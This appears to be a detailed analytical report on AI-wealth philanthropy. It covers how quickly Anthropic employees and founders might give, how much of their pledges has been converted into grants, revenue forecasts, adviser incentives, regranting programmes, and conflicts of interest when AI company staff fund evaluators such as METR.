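| Date | Adviser | Words used | Whose pace | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 report | Longview Philanthropy | "quickly to fill an urgent need" | Its public fund's | The grants were urgent |
| October 2025 | Open Philanthropy | "a narrow window of opportunity" | AI safety donors' | Growing AI dangers and gaps in funding |
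| December 2025 | Coefficient Giving | "generally wants to accelerate the pace of its giving" | Good Ventures' | Its assets had grown about 50% in two years |
| March 2026 | Coefficient Giving | "greater urgency given the possibility of short timelines" | Its own | AI may arrive soon |
| 9 July 2026 | Berger, in Asterisk | "should probably try to spend faster" | Donors with available cash | More money is coming |
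| 23 July 2026 | Coefficient Giving | "the case for giving now rather than waiting a year remains strong" | GiveWell donors' | Early money builds capacity |
| August 2026 | EA Funds | "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure" | Its new fund's | Early money builds capacity |
| September 2026 | Coefficient Giving | "act at the speed the situation demands" | Its own AI grants | AI may arrive soon |
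| Undated | AISTOF, on Manifund | "structured to be fast and capture emerging opportunities" | The fund's | New opportunities |

### Giving before the Anthropic donors arrive

Jeff Kaufman, who works at a biosecurity nonprofit, usually gives away half of his income. In December 2025 he considered drawing on his savings to give more. He explained in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) that many Anthropic employees care about the causes he does and might soon be rich. A group that is short of money today may soon be short of staff and management instead, and his donation would then make less difference.

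In his example, other people will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and a donor has $200,000. If she gives it all now, the charity has $1.2 million this year and $10 million next year. If she splits it evenly, the charity has $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. Her second $100,000 adds 9% to this year's budget if she gives it now, but only 1% to next year's if she waits.

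The donor's money also helps the charity prepare for next year's $10 million. With $1.2 million, it might hire a second manager this year, who can train the staff that the larger sum will pay for. Kaufman wished he had given more to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, before Open Philanthropy began to fund it.

Nothing in the argument depends on when transformative AI arrives. It would work just as well for a museum that expected a huge bequest.

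Kaufman admitted that Anthropic might fail, its stock market listing could take years, and its employees might prefer other causes. One of his readers pointed out that young, unprofitable companies often fail, and that people who counted on FTX's money had ignored this. Another noted that Anthropic's staff would probably not fund campaigns to pause AI development, so a donor who supports such campaigns has no reason to hurry to give before they do.

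The readers disagreed about how the employees would respond to short timelines. One expected them to give most of their money in the first few years, because many of them think powerful AI is close. Another feared that they would be too busy building AI to decide on any donations until it was too late. Both predictions seem plausible to me.

Another objection was that the largest funders can read the same news. If they expect much more money to be available next year, they will move their own grants forward until a dollar does about as much good in either year, and a small donor will then gain little by hurrying. Coefficient Giving later did move money forward. When it raised its spending on global health in July 2026, it halved the good each dollar must do, from the equivalent of giving about $2,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year to the equivalent of giving about $1,000. Anyone who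 funded global health before the change could therefore have found better opportunities than Coefficient Giving's weakest new grants, which supports Kaufman. But the advantage of giving early shrinks once the large funder has adjusted.

Events have mostly strengthened Kaufman's case. He cited a forecasting market that put Anthropic's listing in June 2027, and he used a valuation of $300 billion. The company listed seven months earlier, at $1.5 trillion. Manifund's tally also puts expected AI safety funding for 2026 at about three times the 2025 total. Established funders account for most of that rise, though, and the lock-up keeps many employees from giving much before spring 2027.

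Anschell (2026), in *Preparing for a Flush Future*, followed Kaufman in expecting significantly more money soon. *We need unhobbled donors* (May 2026), by someone who works on AI safety policy and communications, makes the fullest case for speed. It argues from short timelines that new donors may not be ready before the critical period, so existing donors should risk giving too early. It also argues that elections pass, that new researchers need training, and that a policy group can't earn a reputation in a month. These last three points would be reasons to start early even if transformative AI were 20 years away.

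The post suggests ways for people with little cash to take part. An Anthropic employee could borrow against future gifts, though a loan secured on such volatile shares is risky. One donor could also fund AI safety now in return for another's promise to support the first donor's favourite cause later.

### How much to give each year

Michael Dickens, who put much of his money from a technology startup into a donor-advised fund, built a simple model of how fast to give it away. He assumes that his money stops mattering once transformative AI arrives. Early gifts have more time to compound, but waiting lets him give with better information. He isn't sure which effect is stronger, so he would like to give the same amount every year until transformative AI arrives. If he knew that was five years away, he would give 20% of the fund each year, and if it was ten years away, 10%.

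He doesn't know when transformative AI will arrive, so he divides the fund between the possible dates. If the Anthropic researcher with $5 million in her charitable account thinks five years and ten years are equally likely, she assigns $2.5 million to each case. The five-year half pays out $500,000 a year and the ten-year half $250,000, so she gives $750,000 a year for five years. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by then, she gives $250,000 a year for another five.

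In general, if *p*(*t*) is the chance that AI arrives in year *t*, the share of the original fund to give in year *T* is the sum of *p*(*t*)/*t* over every year from *T* onwards. A 10% chance of arrival in two years therefore adds 5 percentage points to the first year's giving, but a 10% chance of arrival in 20 years adds only half a point. The table applies the rule to the researcher's account.

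| Her belief about when AI arrives | First-year gift | Left unspent if the earlier date is right |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly 5 years | $1,000,000 | Nothing |
| Certainly 10 years | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Certainly 20 years | $250,000 | Nothing |
| 5 or 10 years, equally likely | $750,000 | $1.25M |
| 3 or 20 years, equally likely | about $958,000 | about $2.1M |

Dickens used smoother ranges of dates with a midpoint of seven years, and the result in two versions of the model was to give around 20% of the fund in the first year and less later. He recommends redoing the calculation before each gift, because each year without transformative AI is new information.

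Berger told Asterisk that new donors might plausibly spend about 10% of their charitable assets a year. That rate would suit a donor certain of a ten-year timeline. Reich suggested 10% to 20% for anyone with a donor-advised fund. Private foundations in the United States generally have to pay out 5% a year, which would suit a donor who expects a 20-year timeline.

The model leaves out investment returns and the other donors Kaufman worries about. It is built on the assumption that spending evenly over time is best, so it doesn't test whether a gift this year does more good than one next year.

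### When waiting is better

A rough test can include the things that Dickens left out. Suppose a donor holds shares that will grow by a fraction *r* over the next year. Let *d* be the fall in how much good each dollar does, and *h* the chance that money stops mattering before the year is over. Waiting a year is better only if:

(1 + *r*)(1 − *d*)(1 − *h*) > 1

If *d* and *h* are both 10%, the shares have to rise by more than about 23%.

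| *r* | *d* | *h* | Result | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 10% | 0.85 | Give now |
| 20% | 10% | 10% | 0.97 | Give now |
| 30% | 10% | 10% | 1.05 | Wait |
| 40% | 10% | 25% | 0.95 | Give now |

The last row shows why a donor with AI shares can't simply plug in a high return. Rapid AI progress would probably raise the price of her shares and also bring forward the day her money stops mattering, so *r* and *h* may rise together.

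The formula can give the wrong answer if she uses the average return. For example, there might be a 20% chance that AI transforms the world within a year, which would triple the value of her shares but make her donations useless, and an 80% chance that the shares rise by 5%. Her average return is then 44%, and with *d* at 10% the formula gives 1.04, which favours waiting. But most of that return comes from the case where her donations are useless. If she counts only the 5% she earns when donations can still help, the result is 0.76, and she should give now.

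Still, recent history shows the appeal of waiting. Anthropic shares sold for $25.91 in the April 2026 tender and closed at $126 on 4 December. A gift made with the April proceeds would have had to do nearly five times as much good per dollar to match a gift of the same shares in December. Nobody knew this in April, and the shares fell by more than a third within a week of the listing.

The argument for waiting is much weaker once a donor-advised fund has sold the shares and put the money in ordinary investments. Dickens assumes a return of 5% a year after inflation (the first row of the table). One reader told him that funds specialising in AI might return 50% to 100% a year. Dickens replied that shares that have done very well for three to five years have tended to do worse than the market afterwards.

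The hardest number to estimate is *d*. If a dollar's usefulness were inversely proportional to total funding, tripling AI safety funding would make *d* about 67%, and hardly any investment could make up for that. But a Coefficient Giving staff member reported that the good done per dollar stayed about the same while its technical safety grants more than tripled. The field had been short of people to assess grants, so good projects were still waiting for money. On that evidence, *d* was close to zero in 2025.

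An individual donor's money can also do more good if she waits, because she learns. Suppose a year of reading and conversations makes her grants 20% better, while more crowded funding makes every grant 10% less useful. Each of her dollars then does 8% more good next year. Someone who already knows the field well has less to gain from that year, which is another reason many Anthropic employees may not need to wait.

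Rushed grants can do harm as well as waste money. Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches funders with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that giving money away well is hard and isn't "an automatic step". After the FTX Future Fund appeared in 2022, many people left their jobs to start AI safety organisations, and then its money vanished. A group that hires because it expects large donations may have to dismiss those people if the donations never come. Coefficient Giving acknowledged that the future funding it based its own decision on might not arrive.

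### Do advisers gain from speed?

Many advisers report their success as money moved, which gives them a reason to favour speed. If a donor can give $1 million in December or $1.3 million the following year, the later gift might be better, but the earlier one improves this year's total, which the adviser may need to attract staff and funding.

Advisers clearly care about such numbers. Longview publishes its yearly total. In his letter, Berger compared Coefficient Giving with other foundations by money given per staff member, and he was proud of the result. When Coefficient Giving described its plans to support other organisations that raise money for charity, it noted that those organisations had moved about $300 million in 2025.

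Still, neither Longview nor Coefficient Giving charges donors for advice, so they don't earn a commission on a quick grant. Coefficient Giving also has more money than its grantmakers can easily assess grants for, and a few hurried donors wouldn't change its totals much. Companies that run donor-advised funds may benefit when donors give more slowly because, as Reich pointed out, they earn fees on the money they hold.

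It is hard to tell from public statements whether advisers' incentive to move more money affects their advice, since a sincere adviser and a self-interested one could both recommend giving now. The best evidence against a simple bias towards fast giving is Berger's willingness to let AI giving grow more slowly in 2026 to start organisations that might matter later. An adviser who cared only about that year's total would have chosen faster growth. A donor can test an adviser by asking when he last told a client to wait, and why.

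## How much pledged money has become grants

Public data don't show what proportion of newly wealthy AI donors' pledges has reached working organisations. For Anthropic's donors, the proportion is probably very small so far, mainly because they pledged shares they couldn't yet sell. It is much higher for pooled funds, which usually count only money they already hold.

### Four stages of a gift

Promised money can be at any of four stages. It is **pledged** once the donor says she will give it, and **irrevocably transferred** once it belongs to a charity, even if that charity is just the one that runs her donor-advised fund. It is **recommended** once she or a fund manager picks a recipient, and **paid** once an organisation that does the work receives it. Conversion is the amount at a later stage compared with the amount at an earlier one, on a given date.

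The share of pledged money that has become grants depends heavily on which stages you compare. *"Voluntary, revocable"* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic promised $50 million for Bay Area nonprofits, to be given out by the end of 2027 from a charitable account run by the San Francisco Foundation. The first $500,000, or 1% of the pledge, went to a food bank, a winter shelter and two other local groups. If Anthropic had already moved the full $50 million into the account, the share transferred would be 100%. Little can be concluded from either figure because the programme was only a few weeks old.

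A donor can fulfill a pledge without giving money to an operating charity. The OpenAI Foundation had pledged to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026, and the political theorist Rob Reich told Asterisk that it could legally do so by putting the money in a donor-advised fund. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving suspected that the foundation would say it wasn't allowed to do that.

When the share price rises, measuring conversion in dollars makes it look lower than it is. Suppose the Anthropic researcher gave 10,000 of her 50,000 pledged shares in April 2026, when they were worth $25.91 each, and still owed 40,000 on 4 December, when they were worth $126 each. She would have given 20% of the shares she pledged, but only about 5% in dollars, with $259,000 given and about $5 million still owed. It is fairer to count shares until the charity sells them, and dollars after that.

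The value of the founders' pledge also rose with Anthropic's valuation, although the promised share stayed at 80%. In January, when investors valued Anthropic at $350 billion, Fortune (2026) wrote that the pledge could direct tens of billions of dollars to philanthropy. By the November listing, the pledge was worth $112 billion.

### What the public figures show

The table gives the latest public figure at each stage. Anthropic shares are valued at the 4 December 2026 price.

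| Programme and date | Pledged | Irrevocably transferred | Recommended | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Fund, to September 2025 | At least $20M | $20M | At least $11.1M | $11.1M |
| Longview's yearly totals | Not part of the count | Not part of the count | About $30M in 2024, over $60M in 2025 | Not given separately |
| Outside money through Coefficient Giving | Not given separately | Not given separately | Over $100M in 2024, over $200M in 2025 | No public figure |
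| Anthropic employees' pledges and match, late 2026 | About 792M shares ($100B) | At least 37M to 56M shares ($4.7B to $7.1B) | No public figure | No public figure |
| Anthropic founders' pledge, late 2026 | About 1,350M shares ($170B) | No public figure | No public figure | No public figure |
| Anthropic's San Francisco fund, November 2026 | $50M | No public figure | At least $0.5M | $0.5M |

The Frontier AI Fund's 55% can't be fairly compared with the much lower figures in the Anthropic rows, because the fund counts only money it has received. If a donor promised it $5 million and never paid, its percentage would not fall. Longview's 2024 figure is an inference, and some of Coefficient Giving's outside money may only be committed.

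The employees' transfers come from a single round of gifts, in August. Including the match, that round amounts to about 5% to 7% of everything pledged. Any gifts made in other months would raise the share.

Even 5% is a lot of money for this field. The AI safety funders listed in Manifund's tally are together expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, and the shares from that one round are worth at least two and a half times that at the December price. Much of the money will go to other causes, though, and little of it can have paid for any work yet because the lock-up applies to those shares too.

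The founders' row is nearly empty because there is little to report. Canelakes found that Anthropic's filing describes their pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with timing, amounts and recipients undecided. Jan Beckers, by contrast, committed €50 million over three to seven years, so he will have fallen short if he has given only €10 million by 2033. The founders' progress can't be checked this way because they set no dates.

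The day after the listing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said a co-founder would donate within weeks to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children, according to the Associated Press article on WFTV's website. The article doesn't include the co-founder's name or the amount, and the gift won't fund AI safety.

Anthropic's own cash has reached recipients faster than its staff's shares. By late November 2026, the company had given $40 million that year to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards. This was policy spending rather than a charitable gift, so the money did not pass through a donor-advised fund.

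Political gifts are also easier to trace. Transformer used federal election records to count $401,250 in donations from Anthropic employees to four candidates' campaigns. Nobody can count grants from the employees' donor-advised funds this way, because the companies that run the funds report payout rates for all their accounts together. An employee who wants to show the public that she is keeping her pledge has to publish her grants herself.

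### How fast charitable money usually moves

People predicting what Anthropic's donors will do tend to cite one of two very different rates. Reich says that even the wealthy tend to give only 1% or 1.5% a year. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* quotes Nick Allardice, who runs the cash-transfer charity GiveDirectly, as putting the rate for the ultra-wealthy at about 1.2% of their assets. Donor-advised funds pay out a much higher percentage. Reich cites industry figures of 15% to 20% a year, Berger's impression is around 20%, and Ransohoff (2026) uses 20% to 25% in *The third wave of American philanthropy*.

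Both rates can be right because the low one is a share of everything a rich person owns, including money she never meant to give away, while the high one is a share of money that already belongs to a charity. A founder who has pledged shares but still owns them is closer to the first case, and an employee with money in a charitable account is closer to the second.

The table shows what each rate would mean for a pool of $100 billion. It assumes that the pool pays out the same share of its remaining money every year and earns no investment returns.

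| Kind of money | Paid out each year | First-year grants from $100B | Time to pay out half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private wealth of the very rich | 1% to 1.5% | $1B to $1.5B | 46 to 69 years |
| Private foundation at the US minimum | 5% | $5B | About 14 years |
| Ransohoff's assumption for AI donors | 10% | $10B | Between 6 and 7 years |
| Donor-advised funds, on average | 15% to 25% | $15B to $25B | 2 to 4 years |

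The average payout rate for donor-advised funds is a poor guide to how much any one account gives. If ten accounts hold $1 million each, and two donors give away everything this year while the other eight give nothing, the payout rate is 20%, the same as if all ten had given $200,000. Reich told Asterisk that some donors empty their accounts within a few years and others leave the money there for life.

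He expects many Anthropic employees to be slow to make grants because they are young and won't stop working to become full-time philanthropists, and because wealth advisers are telling them to take the tax deduction now and choose a strategy later. Berger was less worried, and thought the tax rules for donated shares were a bigger problem than donor-advised funds, which hold about $300 billion, or about half of what Americans give to charity in a year.

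Earlier technology fortunes give some support to both sides. Transformer notes that Bill Hewlett and Bill Gates set up huge foundations, while Steve Jobs reportedly never did any public philanthropy. Billionaires of that era rarely turned to charity until long after their companies had listed, and often not until they retired. Dustin Moskovitz and Mark Zuckerberg started earlier, around the time Facebook listed. David Callahan, founder of the news site Inside Philanthropy, thinks this changed what people expect of technology founders in mid-career.

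Donors who start giving early can still take a long time to finish. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna launched Good Ventures in 2011. After 14 years they had given away more than $4 billion, roughly a sixth of the money, and had about $21 billion left. The share is small mainly because their fortune kept growing, which could easily happen to Anthropic's founders too.

### The arguments over Anthropic's donors

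There is more doubt about whether the founders will give what they pledged than about whether the employees will. A founder could keep every share without breaking a contract. The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that people in the movement have long worried about "value drift", in which someone's commitments fade over time, and that this has already happened to some of its leading figures.

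A founder's pledge also has no deadline, so he can put off giving each year without deciding to break the pledge. Callahan says the very rich generally tend towards "modest giving or inaction" in the early years. They are busy, and the number of possible causes can paralyse them.

Employees are more likely to give because Anthropic matches their gifts. The August gifts are the best evidence so far that staff will give, since they donated millions of shares three months before they could have sold any on the stock market.

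In March 2026, would-be buyers of Anthropic shares were reportedly struggling to find employees willing to sell. Transformer read this as a sign that staff thought the company was worth more than its valuation. An employee who believes this may sincerely want to give and still put off selling each year in the hope of a higher price.

The optimists mostly point to the donors' character and the size of their fortunes. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher who has sharply criticised effective altruism, expects Anthropic's people to keep most of their promises because they seem intelligent and morally motivated. Callahan also expects them to follow through eventually. He said there isn't much else to do with that much money: "Leave your kid $14b?"

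Callahan therefore agrees with the sceptics about the first few years and with the optimists about the eventual outcome. Reich partly shares this view, because he thinks Silicon Valley donors tend to dislike foundations that last forever. Most of the disagreement is about when the money will come. $1 billion in 2040 would still be very useful to a malaria charity, but it may be worth nothing to a group trying to make AI systems safe before they become very powerful.

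When planning for the next two or three years, I would put more weight on the money in the employees' accounts than on the founders' statements, because those accounts already hold billions of dollars that no employee can take back.

### Forecasts of the total

Ransohoff published the best-known forecast on 19 May 2026. She added up three pools of money, using the companies' valuations at the time, and got about $370 billion:

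- the OpenAI Foundation's 26% of OpenAI, worth $220 billion
- 80% of the Anthropic founders' shares, worth $90 billion
- Anthropic employees' charitable accounts, worth $60 billion

She then assumed everyone would want to spend 10% a year, which gives $37 billion. If both companies doubled in value and the donors aimed for 15%, the total would be roughly $100 billion.

Ransohoff calls this "intended" spending. She warns that actual spending could be much lower, because donors won't spend the money unless they find projects they like. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, says in *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026) that the AI boom could produce $50 billion to $100 billion in annual philanthropic spending over the next few years. Even the bottom of that range is above Ransohoff's main estimate.

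The 10% rate matters as much as the valuations. The next table keeps her asset figures but gives each pool the usual rate for its kind of money: 5% for the OpenAI Foundation, 1.2% for the founders and 20% for the employees' accounts. (The foundation is technically a public charity, but Berger suspects that it will become a private foundation, which would have to pay out 5%.)

| Pool | Assets in May 2026 | Grants a year at 10% | Grants a year at the usual rate |
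|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $220B | $22B | $11B |
| Anthropic founders | $90B | $9B | About $1B |
| Anthropic employees | $60B | $6B | $12B |
| Total | $370B | $37B | About $24B |

The lower total is still very large, but half of it depends on the employees' accounts already holding $60 billion. If they hold only the $5 billion to $7 billion from the August round, they would pay out a little over $1 billion a year, and the total would fall to about $13 billion, nearly all of it from the OpenAI Foundation.

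This could change quickly. If employees transfer everything they have pledged once the lock-up ends, and the shares keep their December price, granting 20% of the accounts each year would come to about $20 billion a year. A charity planning for 2028 could reasonably expect anything from $2 billion to more than $20 billion a year from Anthropic's people across all causes, which is too wide a range to base hiring on.

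Allardice doubts that $50 billion a year will move, but he is still preparing GiveDirectly for more money, with what he described to the Associated Press as "cautious optimism". Berger thought $40 billion a year was the right order of magnitude, but that the range of possible outcomes was much wider than one number suggests. He said that amount would be like starting five more Gates Foundations, though it would add less than 10% to American giving.

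A small prediction market was far more cautious than Ransohoff. Users of Manifold's *By the end of 2030, how much Anthropic money will have been donated to charity?* bet play money on the total, counting gifts from equity and the company match. In a copy from May 2026, the odds were:

| Donated by the end of 2030 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% |
| Under $100M | 12% |
| $100M to $1B | 14% |
| $1B to $3B | 16% |
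| $3B to $10B | 23% |
| $10B to $30B | 16% |
| Over $30B | 13% |

The middle of that forecast is a little over $3 billion. Ransohoff's figures for the Anthropic founders and employees imply $15 billion a year, so two years at that pace would reach the forecast's top range.

Whether the market was too pessimistic depends on what counts as a donation. At Anthropic's own valuation of about $71 a share, the August gifts and their match were worth $2.7 billion to $4 billion. If transfers to donor-advised funds count, a total below $1 billion was ruled out within five months, though the market had given that outcome a 32% chance. If only payments to working charities count, any of the ranges could still prove correct.

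### How much of this is due to advisers

Advisers' "money moved" figures include gifts that donors would have made anyway, so even a perfect record of payments would not show how much good the advisers had done.

Suppose a donor pays *a* dollars to AI safety groups by some date after taking advice, and would have paid *b* dollars by the same date without it. Count each dollar she would have given alone as 1, and let *q* be the value of a dollar given on the adviser's recommendation. The adviser's effect is then:

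*aq* − *b*

Money moved is just *a*. The table shows end-of-2027 figures for three imaginary donors who each give $1 million that year.

| Donor | *a* | *b* | *q* | Money moved | Adviser's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had already decided to give; picks 20% better groups | $1M | $1M | 1.2 | $1M | $200,000 |
| Would have given $400,000 in 2027 and the rest in 2028 | $1M | $400,000 | 1 | $1M | $600,000 |
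| Would have given it all to a hospital | $1M | $0 | 1 | $1M | $1M |

By the end of 2028, the second donor would have given the same total without advice, so the $600,000 difference falls to zero. The only remaining benefit is that she paid sooner, which could be large if a group needed the money in 2027 but small otherwise. The third donor's gift is new money for AI safety, but the hospital loses $1 million.

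Money moved can also understate how much good an adviser does. An adviser who talks a client out of a harmful $1 million grant adds nothing to his total, though he may have done more good than one who arranges an ordinary grant. If he persuades an Anthropic employee to donate shares she would otherwise have kept, he also brings in the company match, which his total may leave out.

Adding up different advisers' totals can also count the same money twice. Open Philanthropy offered to connect its donors with Longview's funds. If one of those donors gave $1 million to the Frontier AI Fund, Coefficient Giving could count the gift as money it had directed, and Longview could count the same $1 million when the fund granted it.

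For a better record, the donor would write down at the first call, before getting any advice, how much she expects to give over the next three years, to which causes and by when. The adviser would then record when each sum was pledged, transferred, recommended and paid, and compare the payments with her plan. Longview already writes down predictions about the projects it recommends, so it could do much the same with its clients' giving plans. It could publish the totals without naming anyone.

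The plan might still be a poor guide to what the donor would have done without advice. People who call an adviser have often just decided to give more, and they might have found good organizations on their own. An adviser with more clients than staff time could check this by choosing at random whom to help first, then comparing the two groups' payments a year later. With only 20 or 30 donors the result would be rough, and one billionaire could distort the average, so the adviser should report what the typical donor did as well as the total.

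## Who decides where the money goes

KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reported that charities for causes from global health to animal welfare were already hoping for gifts from Anthropic's staff when the company listed its shares in November 2026. An employee can choose where to give herself or leave most of the decisions to an adviser or a fund. If most employees choose the same few funds, a few dozen people will decide which AI safety projects get the new money.

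### Why send donors to a few funds

A charity can often raise more by approaching a rich employee directly, but this creates a lot of work when many charities do it. Suppose 300 charities each contact the same 50 employees. Together they make 15,000 pitches, and each charity has to pay fundraisers to make its share. If each charity applies to five funds instead, they write 1,500 applications in total, and professional grantmakers read them.

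People who advise major donors report that most Anthropic employees don't want to be grantmakers and would rather find a manager they trust who shares their view of the problem. The employees work long hours, and judging a charity takes time and skill. Some have found direct pitches stressful.

Competition for these donors also tempts charities to mislead them. A group that wants to reduce the suffering of chickens might describe its project to a climate donor as climate work. Someone might ask an employee for advice when he wants a grant. An employee who wonders which of the people she meets socially will later ask her for money may stop trusting the honest ones too. Since she could be giving for many years, one group's lie could cost other groups later gifts.

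Charities can flatter a fund manager as well as a donor, so funds don't remove the temptation. Foundation staff notice that acquaintances agree with them more and laugh harder at their jokes. But a manager who reads hundreds of applications can compare them, and saying no is part of her job. Some of the people who recommend funds also work for funders, so they have a stake in the advice.

### Do the funds think alike?

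Critics reply that there are few funds, their managers hold similar views, and the AI safety funds coordinate heavily. They accept that giving through funds would reduce dishonesty, but expect it would also lead to fewer experiments, fewer risky grants and less money for anyone who disagrees with the consensus.

The number of funds matters less than how independently they judge. Suppose an unusual project is good, but each of five funds has a 60% chance of rejecting it. If they judge independently, the chance that all five reject it is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If they always make the same decision, that chance is 60%, and adding a sixth fund that decides the same way wouldn't lower it.

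Real funds fall between these extremes. METR, a research group that tests what advanced AI systems can do, lists Longview's pooled funds, the Astralis Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters. Several funders could independently decide that METR does good work, so this overlap doesn't prove groupthink. METR also has reason to want many donors.

Another concern is that the field is small and its people are closely connected. Ajeya Cotra, a former grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, now works at METR. Transformer noted that many groups that monitor companies like Anthropic employ people who share the worldview of Anthropic's staff. Billions of dollars in donations from those staff would give that worldview even more influence.

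Longview Philanthropy uses its private funds partly for riskier projects, so donors who give through a fund aren't limited to safe choices. But outsiders can't check how unusual those grants are, because Longview's reports on the funds are private.

### Giving many people their own budgets

The critics want more regrantors, people who receive a budget from a donor or fund and choose grants themselves. The FTX Future Fund tried this in 2022, explaining in *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) that large funders don't always know about the best opportunities. It began with 21 part-time regrantors and typically offered each between $250,000 and a few million dollars to spend in about six months.

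By April the fund, which is the one best known for regranting, had more than 100 regrantors. Staff checked the regrantors' choices mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually decided within 72 hours. By mid-June the regrantors had made 168 of the fund's 262 grants and investments, but these came to $31 million of the $132 million total. Staff had picked 25 projects themselves, worth about $73 million, more than half of the total.

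The usual objection to the Future Fund's regranting programme is that it wasted a lot of money. This is mostly a guess, since the fund collapsed within weeks of the trial's planned end. Supporters of regranting concede that there was probably waste, but think that a few great successes would make up for it. They also face the practical objection that the Future Fund had staff to recruit and supervise regrantors, while most Anthropic employees have no time to set up anything similar.

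Manifund, which has run a smaller programme every year since 2023, offers to do that work for them. The best example in its *Regranting in 2026* is Timaeus, a research group that four regrantors helped to start with $143,000 in August 2023. Timaeus later merged with another group, Resolution, and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest AI safety grant. Manifund treats the early gift like an investment in a startup and calculates that it grew 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on regranting in total.

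The calculation shows that regrantors can find a promising group before large funders do, but not that the group has made AI safer. It also measures success by whether Coefficient Giving later agreed, so a good project that Coefficient Giving kept refusing would score nothing. That makes it odd evidence for a programme meant to add different opinions.

A smaller grant may be better evidence. In October 2023 a regrantor, Joel Becker, paid $7,200 for five weeks of Rob Long's research on AI consciousness, so that Long didn't have to spend the time applying for jobs. Long founded Eleos AI a year later. It has since raised more than $2 million and evaluated the welfare of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4. A large foundation would rarely notice a need that small. Manifund picked its examples from its successes, but it also publishes its other regrants, so sceptics can check whether any were wasted.

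Regranting is still tiny compared with the money that may be coming. Manifund's 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, and Manifund hoped to raise $5 million for 2026. Distributing $1 billion in budgets of $200,000 each would take 5,000 regrantors. The programme could fund many more early projects without replacing the large funds.

Regranting may not bring in many new opinions. Manifund says many of its best regrantors have worked at AI companies. Becker went from regranting to METR, and Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* lists him as a candidate for a new budget now that he works at Anthropic. A donor who wants different opinions has to choose more regrantors and choose them from outside this circle.

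Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* describes how employees with at least $50,000 to give can also act as their own regrantors. Most donor-advised funds pay only established charities, so an independent researcher needs a charity to receive the money for him. Manifund does so and handles the contracts and payments. The donor also publishes her reasons, which other funders can use. One $8,000 regrant, for a review of AI safety research, led Coefficient Giving to pay for the rest of the project.

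A public database could help donors find projects without letting someone else decide for them. In April 2026, *We're building grantmaking.ai* announced one, along with a $1 million round that could fund 20 to 200 projects at $5,000 to $50,000 each. If the database works, donors could see which projects the funds have passed over.

### Who pays the advisers

Coefficient Giving helps pay for Longview's free advice. In November 2025 its grants database listed ten grants under *Longview Philanthropy*, totaling about $22.3 million.

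| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| General support, October 2024 | $15,961,273 |
| Earlier general support | $4,020,258 |
| AI policy work at the OECD | $770,076 |
| Free research and education on effective giving | $595,426 |
| Nuclear security grantmaking | $500,000 |
| Five smaller grants | $404,557 |

Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — General Support (October 2024)* gave the original amount of the grant as $15,162,840, about $800,000 less than the later figure. The money was for operating costs. If each of the 24 people Longview employed in late 2025 cost $300,000 a year, the grant alone would cover all of them for more than two years.

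The nuclear grant supported the grantmaking work of Carl Robichaud, an adviser at Longview, for two years from April 2022, according to Open Philanthropy.

None of this gives Coefficient Giving a vote on what Longview recommends. Longview also has good reason to differ from its funder, because it tells clients they can fill gaps the largest donors leave. But Longview might find it awkward to tell a client that Coefficient Giving's favourite group is overrated. A better test of Longview's independence would be how often it backs groups that Coefficient Giving has rejected and advises against groups that Coefficient Giving funds.

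Referrals link the advisers more closely. In an October 2025 post, Coefficient Giving, then under its old name, described Longview and AISTOF as independent and offered to refer donors to their funds. If a donor asks Coefficient Giving for advice and gives to a Longview fund on its suggestion, Coefficient Giving has both chosen her second adviser and helped to fund it, though she may believe she has found an independent opinion.

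Coefficient Giving has openly asked other donors to correct its blind spots. Transformer pointed out that this works only if Anthropic's employees don't leave their donation decisions to Coefficient Giving, which is Transformer's main funder.

### When AI company staff fund the people who judge AI companies

Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the groups that check Anthropic's safety claims. Under the safety policy it adopted in February 2026, Anthropic wants outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, admitted that they might be hard to find. He wrote that many Anthropic employees are socially part of the AI safety community and could be "a major source of donations" to potential reviewers.

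Suppose a reviewer gets $4 million of its $10 million budget from Anthropic staff, then finds a serious problem in a new Anthropic model. The reviewer's director could worry about next year's budget even if nobody at Anthropic makes a threat. Reporting the problem could also lower Anthropic's share price, which would leave the same donors with less to give.

METR has tightened its rules on donations from people at AI companies. Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from AI company employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and the people it worked with directly on major risk decisions, and that it was usually stricter in practice. By November it was refusing all donations "made by or at the direction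 of frontier AI company employees".

This rule now costs METR donations from many of the people most likely to understand its work and have money to support it. METR competes with AI companies for researchers, and Barnes wrote that fundraising limits its hiring. The rule also doesn't make METR completely independent of the companies, because they give it a lot of free access to their models.

A pooled fund complicates the rule further. If an Anthropic employee gives $1 million to a fund and its managers decide on their own to support METR, the employee hasn't directed the grant. METR's wording seems to allow this, and METR already accepts money from Longview's pooled funds. The arrangement protects METR from pressure by any one donor, but less well if most of the fund's money comes from Anthropic staff and the managers are afraid to upset them.

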